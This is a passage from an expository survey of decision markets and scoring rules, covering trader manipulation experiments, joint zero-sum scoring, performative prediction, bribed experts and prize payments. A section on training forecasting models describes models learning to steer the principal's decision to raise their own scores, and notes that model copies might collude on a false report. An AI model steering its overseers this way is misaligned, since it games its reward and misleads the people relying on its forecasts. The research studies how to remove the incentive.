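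In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone. The computer drew from both urns, from one urn at random, from the one with the higher price, or from one chosen by a rule that favored the higher price. Where lying could earn a trader more, the total pricing error across the two markets was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns and 5.7 points higher when it followed the price. Where lying could not earn more, the error did not rise significantly. The worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time when the computer followed the price and 17.4% of the time when it drew from both. The effect is modest, given that traders earned five times as much on average by manipulating the price as by being honest, and the screen displayed the expected payoffs.

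The rule that made the higher-priced urn more likely, but not certain, to be chosen did no better at preventing manipulation, and it chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a principal should follow the prices. Their result is little evidence about properly scaled randomisation, because they do not mention dividing pay by the chance of choosing an urn, and without that step theory does not predict honesty. Their rule also randomised heavily. With the same prices, a principal who took the lower-priced urn only 5% of the time would have chosen the worse urn about 24% of the time.

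In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and Teschner and colleagues report that manipulation disappeared. The pricing error was 0.6 points lower when the computer followed the price than when it chose at random. But the standard error was 5.0 points, so the data are also consistent with an effect as large as the one for lone traders. The experiment shows that paired traders did not manipulate on a large scale, but it does not rule out smaller manipulation.

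Teschner and colleagues also describe the American Civics Exchange, a market on political events that awarded prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. Traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, so the exchange switched to an unannounced closing time. In a decision market, an unannounced closing time would deter a trader from understating the forecast for the better action, because another trader might correct the price before the market closed. It would be less effective at deterring a trader from overstating the forecast for the worse action, because later traders have little reason to correct that price.

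In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used simple learning programs in place of human forecasters. Each program saw a ball from one of two urns, changed the current forecasts and adjusted its strategy to raise its logarithmic score. When the principal took the action with the highest forecast 90% of the time and scaled the payments, the forecasts became almost as accurate as the information allowed.

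Under the max rule, most programs forecasting alone still learned to report honestly. The others learned that, after seeing a favorable ball from one urn, they should understate their forecast for the urn they had no information about. With three programs, the first learned to overstate its forecasts for both urns, and the later ones corrected them. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under randomisation, but the first program received most of the reward. These programs learned by small adjustments, which made it hard to discover a lie that increases the reward only when it is large enough to change the decision. A program that could reason about how the reward is calculated would not have this difficulty.

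### Decision markets in use

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used a market to decide which published experiments to repeat. In it, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 studies would replicate. They knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. The random choices gave studies with middling prices some chance of being tested, which is necessary for honest pricing of every study. Of the selected studies, 54% replicated, but this rate is weak evidence about the traders' incentives.

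In 2025, the blockchain network Optimism tried using decision markets to award grants. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. In Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and an ordinary grants council each chose five projects to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens, with the aim of attracting deposits. After about three months, deposits had grown more among the market's choices. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes this to one outlier, which the council had ranked just below its cutoff. Forecasters traded with play money, so the trial could not show what they would do with their own money at stake.

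*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using prediction-style markets for real decisions as generally hard, and cites Othman and Sandholm's manipulation as a reason. Outside interests add to the difficulty. A forum post, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, considers a proposer who would gain $1 million if a market approved a project. If other traders offer only 10 million tokens for sale, and supporting the price costs $0.04 per token, the proposer can secure approval for $400,000. If the market rejects the project, it voids the trades and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it.

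## Scoring two forecasters against each other

A trader in a decision market profits by getting the principal to take the action that the previous trader misjudged most. If all forecasters knew the true probabilities and reported them, there would be no such error to exploit. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto proposes a payment that works on this principle in *Joint Scoring Rules*, mainly for AI systems that make forecasts. The principal asks two or more equally informed forecasters about every action, and they all report at the same time. Each forecaster then receives their own score for the action taken, minus the average of the others' scores:

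payment to forecaster i = sᵢ − (sum of the others' scores)/(n − 1).

Here n is the number of forecasters, and s comes from any strictly proper symmetric rule, such as the quadratic or logarithmic rule. The payments always sum to zero, so a principal who hires people would have to add a fixed fee.

### Why steering stops paying

Suppose there are two forecasters, and the principal takes an action whose true probability of success is q. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reported p for it expects a score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². A lone expert steers to reduce the middle term, q(1 − q), but that term is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels when the principal subtracts one score from the other. If they reported p₁ and p₂, the first expects

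(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Taking an easier action raises both scores equally, so the payments don't change. This is why a symmetric rule can work with two experts, even though it always fails with one under the max rule.

The principal also needs a way to choose when the forecasts conflict. Under Hudson's main proposal, the optimistic-max rule, the principal takes the action that received the highest forecast from any forecaster. The table applies this rule to the earlier example, in which A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25.

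| First forecaster's reports for A and B | Second forecaster's reports for A and B | Action taken | First expects | Second expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.25 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.5 and 0.25 | B | −0.0676 | 0.0676 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.5 and 0.51 | B | 0 | 0 |

Reporting 0.2 for A, the lie that benefited a lone expert, now lowers the liar's expected score by 0.09 if the other forecaster is honest. If both tell this lie, the principal takes B, but either could gain 0.09 by reporting 0.5 for A instead. If both overstate B at 0.51, either could gain 0.0676 by reporting 0.25 for it, because the other's 0.51 would still make the principal take B. Only the first row is an equilibrium, meaning that neither forecaster could raise their expected score by changing only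 their own reports.

### The proof

Hudson proves more generally that in every equilibrium under the optimistic-max rule, the principal takes the best action and every forecaster gives an honest forecast for it.

The proof first shows that every forecaster's expected payment is zero in equilibrium. A forecaster who reports the truth about every action can't expect less than zero, because no other forecaster can have a higher expected score on whichever action the principal takes. Since every forecaster can secure at least zero and the payments add up to zero, none can expect more.

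Let a be the true probability of success for the best action, A. If either forecaster reports more than a for some action, the principal takes an action with a forecast above a, which must be an overstatement. The forecaster who didn't give that forecast can report the action's true probability without changing the decision. They would then be more accurate than the one who overstated it and would have an expected score above zero, so neither forecaster reports more than a in equilibrium.

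Suppose instead that nobody reports more than a for any action, but someone reports less than a for A. Another forecaster can then report a for A, which makes the principal take A, and again expect a score above zero. (A fixed tie-breaking rule handles equal forecasts.) So in equilibrium everyone reports a for A and nobody reports more than a for any other action, and the principal therefore takes A.

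An equilibrium also exists, because if everyone else is honest, no lie can raise a forecaster's expected payment above zero. The proof also works with more than two outcomes, given any consistent ranking of outcome distributions, and the forecasters honestly report the whole distribution for the action taken.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric payment can achieve this only if it is zero-sum. The 2025 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* states the result for payments that must work for any preferences the principal might have. The result doesn't rule out Othman and Sandholm's payment, which is asymmetric.

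### Using all the forecasts

A principal may not want to ignore the less favorable forecasts. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts works with two forecasters, provided that mixing two distributions with the same third one never changes which the principal prefers. Expected utility satisfies this condition. If one forecaster understates A, the other can cancel the effect by reporting A truthfully and B as 0. The false report for B doesn't lower that forecaster's score if the principal takes A.

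With three forecasters, one may not be able to change the decision alone. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, but all three forecasters report 0 for A and 0.6 for B. Even if one of them switches to 1 for A and 0 for B, the average forecast is only 0.33 for A and still 0.4 for B, so the principal still takes B, the worse action.

Two of the three forecasters could change the decision together. If both report 0.9 for A and 0 for B, A's average rises to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.2. Each of the two then expects a score of 0.405, and the third's expected score falls. Hudson therefore proves the result for more than two forecasters only in strong equilibria, where no group of forecasters can change its reports so that some members gain and none lose.

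The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* also states that a little randomness makes averaging safe for any number of forecasters. The principal averages all the forecasts with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise leaves out one forecaster at random. The example above is a counterexample when ε is small, such as ε = 0.01. A forecaster has to report less than 0.4 for B to get A taken when one of the others is left out. That report lowers the forecaster's score by more than 0.04 in the 99% of cases where the principal still takes B, and raises it by about 0.8 in fewer than 1% of cases. The 2025 paper omits this rule but keeps a simpler one that works here, in which the principal picks one forecaster at random and takes the action that forecaster rates highest.

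### Forecasts for the other actions

Under the optimistic-max rule, forecasters have no reason to lie about untaken actions, and competition limits how much they can lie in equilibrium. Suppose actions A and B succeed with probabilities a and b, where a is larger. If one forecaster misstates B's probability by more than a − b, the other can report slightly more than a for B, so that the principal takes B, and win by being more accurate. With true values of 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B, every equilibrium forecast for B must therefore be between 0.30 and 0.60 under the quadratic rule, whereas a lone expert paid by Othman and Sandholm's rule could report 0 for B.

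The limit on a forecast's error is tight for an action almost as good as the best and loose for a much worse one. If the true probabilities are 0.5 for the best action and 0.25 for B, the quadratic rule allows any forecast from 0 to 0.5 for B. The logarithmic rule allows only 0.08 to 0.5, because it penalizes forecasts near 0 more heavily.

The disagreement-seeking rule makes honesty about every action strictly best. Under this rule, the principal takes an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise takes the one with the highest forecast. If both forecasters misstate B in the same way, either can report the truth instead. The principal then takes B because the forecasts differ, and the honest forecaster has the higher expected score. If both are honest, a forecaster who changes the forecast for B from 0.25 to 0.24 gets B taken but lowers their own expected score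 by 0.0001. In equilibrium, the forecasters agree on every action and the principal takes the best one. The earlier impossibility result for deterministic rules doesn't apply, because the principal now has a second report to compare with the first.

The rule depends on exact agreement. If one forecaster rounds 0.253 to 0.25, the principal may take B because of the rounding. Real forecasts nearly always differ slightly, so the principal's choice would have little to do with which action was best.

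Partial randomisation is more practical. Hudson proves that a principal using the highest forecasts can randomise among only the actions it finds acceptable and still make honesty about each of them strictly best in equilibrium. A hospital could then occasionally try its second-best treatment and never use one that it expected to kill the patient. With a lone expert, every action generally needs some chance of being chosen. Hudson's result requires only mild conditions, such as that a better forecast for an action must not remove its chance of being chosen.

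To find the best of 1,000 actions in ten comparisons, the principal can split them into two groups, ask what would happen if it chose from each, keep the better group, and repeat. Hudson shows that one comparison is enough if a separate forecaster first predicts which action the principal will choose, since the principal can then compare that action with all the rest.

### Training models against themselves

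Hudson tested the payment in the simulation described earlier, where models learned to steer the principal's choice because training rewarded them for it. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, which also depended on eight variables describing the situation, and the principal's preferences were random.

The first experiment compared this training with two zero-sum versions. In one, called "exact", the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Each forecast was trained against the other, which was held fixed for that step.

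Both zero-sum versions became more accurate about the chosen action and about all actions. They also kept raising the principal's utility after it had levelled off under ordinary training. Ordinary training gave higher scores only on the chosen action, because the forecaster steered the principal's choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* plots these results as learning curves, and the differences between each zero-sum version and ordinary training are statistically significant.

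A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. It compared the two zero-sum versions with training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice, much like training only on historical data. Exact competition gave almost the same results as this third method, as expected, because a model scores the same as an identical copy whichever action is chosen and so can't gain by changing the choice. The dropout version removed steering faster, and ended with more accurate forecasts and higher utility for the principal. Its advantage was statistically significant over the third method but not over exact competition.

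The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, compared more than two forecasts, trained on historical data first, or let the principal choose only among actions of above-median utility. They are good evidence that zero-sum training removes the incentive in this environment, but they don't test the main theorem directly, because the simulated principal chose at random instead of always taking the action with the best forecast.

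### When forecasters know different things

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster can again gain by steering the principal's choice, as in a decision market. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.1. The first forecaster knows this, but the second believes and reports 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B. If the first is honest, the principal takes A, and the first's expected score is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. If the first reports 0 for A, the principal takes B under either the optimistic or the averaging rule, and the first's expected score rises to (0.55 − 0.1)² = 0.2025.

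Another weakness of the optimistic rule is that the principal will favor actions that someone has overrated, because the highest forecast for an action will tend to be too high if forecasters make independent errors.

Differences in the forecasters' information had no effect in the simulation. Hudson nevertheless considers a general theoretical solution unlikely without unrealistic assumptions, according to *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, the project's page on the research-funding site Manifund. Two dropout versions of one model largely avoid the problem because they have the same training and receive the same inputs. The dropout experiment is therefore weak evidence about two human consultants with different sources, one of whom may be consistently better informed about a particular action.

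This scoring discourages collusion. The forecasters' total pay is zero whatever they report, so they can't raise it by agreeing to lie, and any forecaster who breaks such an agreement gains at the others' expense. But lying together doesn't lower their total pay either, so a small bribe from the seller of campaign B could persuade them to do it if they trusted each other to keep the agreement. Two copies of one model might also make the same false report without communicating, if each predicts that the other will reason the same way.

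The forecasters also have to reach an equilibrium. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly won't lose on average, whatever the others do, but might score higher by misreporting if the others are making mistakes.

### A simpler scheme with two forecasters

Caspar Oesterheld objected to an early version of the mechanism by Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, pointing out that if two forecasters know the same things, the principal can split the job between them. The first recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility. The second forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. The first wants the best action, and the second reports honestly because it can't influence the choice. The principal gets the same decision and full forecast as under the original mechanism. Unlike zero-sum scoring, this arrangement also keeps both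 forecasters honest when their beliefs differ.

Hudson replied that the simpler scheme requires the principal to state its utility, while zero-sum scoring only requires it to choose between forecasts. This matters for AI systems because if people could write down everything they wanted, they could train a system to pursue it directly. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that paying according to the principal's utility can fail when the outcome changes what the principal wants or can report.

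Oesterheld answered that the principal doesn't have to write down a utility function in advance. It only has to judge the one outcome that occurs and pay accordingly. Under zero-sum scoring, it has to compare whole distributions over possible outcomes, which may be harder and may reward forecasters for finding actions whose forecasts look better than they are. This objection is serious when there are many outcomes. It is weaker for a firm that only wants to know whether it will meet a sales target, but such a firm doesn't need a second forecaster.

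Oesterheld did concede one advantage of zero-sum scoring, that it works for principals who do not maximise expected utility. The council that would rather toss a coin than choose between two towns can't design payments that make a lone expert strictly prefer to recommend the coin toss. With two equally informed forecasters, it could compare the forecasts and decide for itself to toss the coin.

The schemes also differ in whether both parties can gain from a side deal. Suppose action A has a 0.5 probability of success and B has 0.25, and that the recommender receives 1 for a success while the forecaster receives ten times the quadratic score. Their combined expected payment is 0.5 + 7.5 = 8 if the principal takes A and 0.25 + 8.125 = 8.375 if the principal takes B. The forecaster could therefore pay the recommender to choose B, and both would gain. The principal can prevent this by making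 the recommender's payment for success large enough relative to the forecaster's score. Under zero-sum scoring, the combined payment is fixed, so no side deal can benefit both.

### When a forecast changes its own outcome

So far, forecasts have affected the result only through the principal's choice of action. A forecast of a single event can also change that event's probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this does not happen, and that McCarthy made the assumption explicitly in 1956.

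Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care if a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70%. The risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other leaves it at 90%. The best-paid forecast is exactly 70%, which denies the patient extra care. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the care makes accuracy possible, but a lone forecaster paid by a symmetric rule then has an incentive to influence the hospital's decision. An accurate forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.91 without the care and 0.84 with it, so the forecaster claims that the care would increase the risk of death, and the hospital withholds it. Using two competing forecasters would remove this incentive. Because the hospital knows which outcome it wants, it could also remove the incentive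 by paying one forecaster by Othman and Sandholm's rule for predictions of survival.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the single-forecast problem in general. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after its publication. In their example, a newspaper forecasts the chance p of a run on a bank, and its readers react, so the true chance becomes

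F(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows what the quadratic rule used here would pay.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a bank run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.922 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.910 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.760 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.910 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes it very likely but not certain. A small exaggeration pays because the loss of accuracy is proportional to its square, while the gain from making the event more predictable is proportional to the exaggeration itself. Under the quadratic rule, a best report p strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

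p − F(p) = F′(p)(p − ½).

For example, if each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points, a forecaster whose best report is 0.9 believes the event has only a 0.82 chance of happening.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. When they draw the forecast's influence from a broad class of smooth random functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, the principal can design a rule that makes the error as small as it likes. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability, so an expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With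 three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Scoring two forecasters against each other can help here too. Suppose the principal publishes the first forecaster's forecast, p, and the second forecaster sees it before making a forecast that stays hidden until the outcome is known. The second forecaster does best by reporting F(p), so the first has an expected score of −(p − F(p))² and does best by choosing a fixed point, where F(p) = p. Announcing a certain bank run would now give the first forecaster an expected score of −0.0029, compared with 0 at a fixed point. But all fixed points give the same expected score, so the first forecaster has no reason to prefer a forecast that leads to a 10% chance of a run over one that leads to a 90% chance.

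## When the expert has a stake, dislikes risk or must pay to learn

The guarantees so far assume an expert who cares only about average pay and already knows everything worth reporting. But many advisers have a friend who sells one of the options, worry about losing money, or would need to do costly research before they could report anything useful. Each problem needs its own correction.

### How large a private benefit defeats the payment

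Suppose the firm uses Othman and Sandholm's rule, which pays 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure, where p is the forecast and each unit is worth $1,000. An expert who believes campaign A has a 0.6 chance of success and campaign B a 0.45 chance expects $360 from an honest forecast if the firm runs A and $202.50 if it runs B. If the agency behind B offers the expert $200 to get B run, the expert does better by steering the firm to B, for an expected total of $402.50.

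An expert who privately benefits from the worse action gains by steering the principal toward it when that benefit exceeds K(a² − b²), where K is the number of dollars paid per unit of score and a and b are the probabilities that the better and worse actions succeed.

| Beliefs for A and B | Benefit that defeats $1,000 per unit | Scale needed to resist $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.05 | $807.50 | $248 |
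| 0.5 and 0.25 | $187.50 | $1,067 |
| 0.6 and 0.45 | $157.50 | $1,270 |
| 0.6 and 0.59 | $11.90 | $16,807 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | $7.50 | $26,667 |

No scale is large enough for every case, because the two probabilities can be arbitrarily close, but when they are close the firm loses little by running the wrong campaign. A benefit of $200 can lower the firm's chance of success by at most √(200/K), where K is the scale in dollars per unit. This limit is 0.45 at $1,000 per unit and 0.1 at $20,000.

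As with other kinds of steering, the expert still forecasts B honestly, so the firm can't detect the side payment by checking forecasts against results.

### Deducting the benefit

If the principal knows what the expert stands to gain, it can subtract that amount from the payment. Boutilier developed this idea for cases such as a mayor asking a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park. Suppose renting a banquet hall costs $2,000 and rain in the park would cost the town $5,000, so the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 0.4. The mayor pays the forecaster $1,000 per unit of quadratic score, and the hall's owner gives the forecaster $50 if the mayor rents it. The table shows what the forecaster expects to receive if they believe the chance of rain is 0.3.

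| Report | Venue | Expected score | Total with the $50 | Total if the mayor deducts $50 for the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Park | $790 | $790 | $790 |
| 0.4 | Hall | $780 | $830 | $780 |

Boutilier calls the mayor's payment a compensation rule, and the sum of this payment and the private benefit the net score. The forecaster maximises the net score, so the mayor proceeds as follows:

1. Work out what the forecaster gains from each decision under each outcome.
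2. Choose a strictly proper scoring rule for the net score.
3. Pay that score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision taken and the outcome that followed.

Boutilier proves that every strictly proper compensation rule has this form. A more literal compensation pays the forecaster the difference between what their favorite decision would have brought them and what the actual decision brings them. Here, the mayor would pay $50 for a forecast that leads to the park and nothing for one that leads to the hall. The forecaster gets $50 in total either way, so they have no reason either to lie or to be accurate.

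The deduction can leave the forecaster worse off for taking part. If the kickback were $900, a forecaster who believed 0.5 would expect a score of $750, lose $900 to the deduction, and owe the mayor $150 on average. Even a forecaster who believed 0.3, and expected $790, might stay silent in the hope that the mayor would rent the hall without advice. A fixed fee of $150 solves both problems, because the net score is then worth at least $900 whatever the forecaster believes. The fee can become expensive, so Boutilier recommends experts whose interests are small or mostly agree with the principal's, or whose job requires them to forecast.

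The mayor only needs to announce the net score and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the eventual decision, and doesn't have to reveal the threshold of 0.4.

### When the principal knows the benefit only roughly

Suppose the principal knows each private benefit only to within a range of width δ, and deducts an estimate chosen from that range. Boutilier proves that the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, since the estimate may be δ too low for one decision and δ too high for another. If the principal always uses the same point in the range, such as the lower end, the errors partly cancel and the bound falls to δ.

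A strictly proper net score also limits how far the expert will misreport for this gain. If the kickback is between $40 and $60 and the mayor deducts $50, the forecaster gains at most $10 by changing the venue. At $1,000 per unit, misreporting by 0.1 costs $10, so the forecaster lies only if their true belief is within 0.1 of the threshold. Choosing the wrong venue then costs the town at most 0.1 × $5,000 = $500. Quadrupling the scale would halve this limit. The mayor could also make errors costly only near 0.4, where they can change the decision.

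Because the mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, any strictly proper rule works for the net score, including a symmetric one. The firm with two campaigns can make the same deduction, but its net score must also pass the test for the max rule. If it uses Othman and Sandholm's rule and deducts $200 whenever it runs B, the expert's total from B falls back to $202.50, and the expert again earns the most by reporting honestly. But the firm can't concentrate the penalties around one threshold, because the max rule can switch between campaigns at any probability.

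If the principal knows only an upper limit on the size of an expert's interests, some manipulation is unavoidable. Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove this in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* for a city that asks experts about the risk of extreme weather and invests more in flood barriers when the risk is higher. As with forecasts that influence their own outcome, an expert who exaggerates by a small enough amount always gains more than they lose from being less accurate.

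Suppose the city pays its experts by the quadratic rule, divides a budget of $100,000 equally among them, and invests $10 million times their average forecast. An expert who privately receives 0.1% of the investment does best by overstating the risk by 0.05. This raises the investment by $500,000 if the city asks nobody else, but by only $50,000 if it asks ten experts. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no payment scheme can do better in the worst case than a distortion inversely proportional to both the budget and the number of experts.

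They also find that a large enough budget can completely stop bribery by an outsider. In their model, the briber promises an expert a share of the whole investment, including the part the city would have made anyway. Suppose a construction company earns 10% of the investment and the ten experts honestly believe the risk is 0.3. Bribing one of them with a 0.1% share costs the company about $3,050 and brings in $5,000. If the city doubles its budget to $200,000, the same bribe costs about $3,025 and brings in only $2,500.

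### Paying with a chance of a prize

A dislike of risk distorts the forecast under Othman and Sandholm's rule, but not the choice of action. Success pays more than failure at any report above 0, so every expert who likes money wants the best action taken, however they feel about risk. But an expert who dislikes risk shifts the report towards 0, where success and failure pay the same. Suppose the firm also pays the expert a fee of 1 unit to keep the total from going below zero, and the expert's satisfaction grows with the square root of pay. An expert who believes the probability is 0.6 does best to report about 0.50.

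*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* surveys the remedies. A principal who knows how the expert values money can adjust the payments to match. For the expert above, it would pay the square of the score, so that the expert's satisfaction equals the score. If the report and the outcome fully determine the payment, a principal who doesn't know how the expert values money can generally learn only whether success is more likely than failure. To elicit exact probabilities, the principal has to add a lottery to the payment.

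The principal offers a fixed prize and uses the score as the chance of winning it. An expert who simply prefers winning to not winning then maximises that chance, and so behaves like a risk-neutral expert who maximises the expected score. As *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes, any bounded proper rule can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For Othman and Sandholm's rule, the principal adds 1 and divides by 2, so the chance of winning is

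- (1 + 2p − p²)/2 after a success,
- (1 − p²)/2 after a failure.

An expert who reports r for an action with true probability q has an overall chance of winning of (1 + q² − (q − r)²)/2. An expert who believes the probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B has a 62.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 53.1% chance by steering the firm to B.

A simple procedure, which Healy (2026) presents in *ExpEcon Methods* as a list of choices, produces the same chances. The principal draws a random number x between 0 and 1. When x is below the reported probability, the expert wins the prize if the campaign succeeds. Otherwise, the expert wins it in a lottery with chance x. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the expert reports 0.4. If x is 0.5, the expert gets a 50% lottery instead of a 60% bet on the campaign. An honest report gives the expert the better of the two chances for every possible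 draw, and the expert never has to combine them in a formula.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that prize payments still work only if the prize is worth as much to the expert after a success as after a failure. An employee who will lose their job if the campaign fails may value $1,000 much more after a failure. If they value it twice as much and believe the chance of success is 0.6, they do best by reporting 0.43. The principal would also find it hard to deduct a private benefit from a prize payment, because they would have to know what chance of winning the prize is worth as much to the expert as, say, a $200 bribe.

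### Does prize payment work in practice?

Experiments usually test the ordinary quadratic rule with the score paid as a chance of winning a prize. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule, after Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. Experimenters give participants a known probability, such as the share of red balls in an urn, and check whether they report it.

*Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) compared cash and prize payments among 120 participants. For probabilities other than one half, risk-averse participants were off by 0.15 on average under cash payment and by 0.09 under prize payment. Their reports were also closer to one half under cash, as the theory predicts. Participants who were not risk-averse were about equally accurate under both. This is fairly direct evidence that prize payment corrects for risk aversion.

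Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found a different problem. When they showed participants the chances of winning for each report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they hid these figures and said only that honesty gave the best chance. The false reports tended towards one half, and participants' attitudes to risk did not explain them. One explanation is that a small lie seems to insure against the unlikely outcome at little loss. Someone who knows the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.7 lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% in the likely case, but raises it from 36% to 51% in the unlikely one. The overall loss is only 1 percentage point. Under the rule for the firm, it would be half a point, and this kind of insurance would pull reports towards 0 instead of one half.

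In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel got much better results with a different screen design. When 12 of 20 balls were red, 96.6% of individuals answered correctly under the binarized rule, 91.7% under Healy's list and 92.1% when they could not see the incentives. But 89.8% answered correctly under an improper rule, although reporting certainty would have raised their chance of winning from 52% to 60%. Many participants were apparently honest for reasons other than the payment. In their online comparison, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (2026), Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found larger errors under the binarized rule than when they paid nothing for accuracy.

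A principal who uses prize payment should therefore keep the screen simple and tell the expert plainly that honesty gives the best chance of winning. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the mechanism only in the instructions. All these experiments fixed the event in advance, so they don't show whether people would steer a decision under prize payment. The prizes in the American experiments were only $8, and a consultant with more at stake might study the formula more closely.

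### Paying for research

Every strictly proper rule rewards an expert for learning more, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) stresses that some rules reward it much more strongly than others. Suppose an expert thinks that campaigns A and B each have a 0.5 chance of success. A study would show which campaign has a 0.8 chance and which has a 0.2 chance, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The firm would then run the better campaign.

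| Payment | Expected pay without the study | Expected pay with the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othman and Sandholm's rule | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 1 unit for a success | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Othman and Sandholm's rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.82 | 0.195 |

At $1,000 per unit, an expert would do a $350 study only under the first payment. That payment gives the strongest incentive to study because it can also charge the expert up to $1,000. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, no rule gives a stronger incentive than the plain payment for success. The slope of T is f − g, which then can't exceed 1, so raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 can't add more than 0.3 to the expert's pay.

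For a single event that the report can't influence, a different rule is best when payments are bounded. According to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, an honest expert's expected score under this rule is V-shaped, with the low point at the probability the expert would report without doing the study. The firm can't use this rule because the left side of the V would reward steering.

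A payment that rewards accurate forecasts can also lead experts to choose research that doesn't help the firm. Suppose an expert believes 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, and has time for one of two studies. The first would show that A's chance of success is either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal odds. The firm would run A in both cases, so the study wouldn't improve its decision. The second has a 1 in 8 chance of showing that B would succeed with probability 0.8, and would otherwise show that B is certain to fail. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the first study is worth 0.04 to the expert and the second only 0.019. Under a plain payment for success, the first is worth nothing and the second 0.0125. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that only payments linear in the principal's utility reward the best recommendation without making experts prefer irrelevant research to relevant research.

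### How large a share to give

The principal must still decide how large a share to give the expert, usually without knowing what research is possible or what it would cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the contract with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much less the principal ends up with than if it had chosen the research itself and paid only the cost of that research. They measure profit relative to the best the principal could do without research.

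With one expert, the principal should give the expert half of this profit. Let H be the value of the best research before subtracting its cost, and let α be the expert's share.

- If the research is free, the principal gives away αH for nothing, so its regret is αH.
- If the research costs slightly more than αH, the expert doesn't do it, and the principal's regret is almost H − αH.

Setting α to one half minimizes the larger of these, which limits regret to H/2. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other contract achieves this limit, even one where the expert also gives forecasts.

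If a success is worth $100,000 to the firm, the study in the table above is worth $30,000. A 10% share would give the expert $3,000, so the expert wouldn't run a study costing $3,100, and the firm would miss a net gain of $26,900. With a half share, the firm's regret can't exceed $15,000. But the expert would receive half of what the firm earned above the $50,000 it could expect without research. The expert would therefore gain $25,000 after a success and owe $25,000 after a failure, and few experts could accept such a contract. The contract also gives them no reason to forecast the result accurately, although the firm could add a small payment under Othman and Sandholm's rule to give them one.

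With n experts, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, and regret can reach n/(n + 1) of H. Nine experts would get 10% each and leave the firm with 10%. The firm has to pay them all because any one of them might be the only person able to do the crucial study. The guarantee assumes that the experts settle on the equilibrium that is best for the firm. There may be another equilibrium in which nobody does research because each expects the others not to.

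Knowing more about the costs allows a much smaller share. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend a result by the economist Chassang, which guarantees a principal with one expert at least

(1 − α)(v − c/α)

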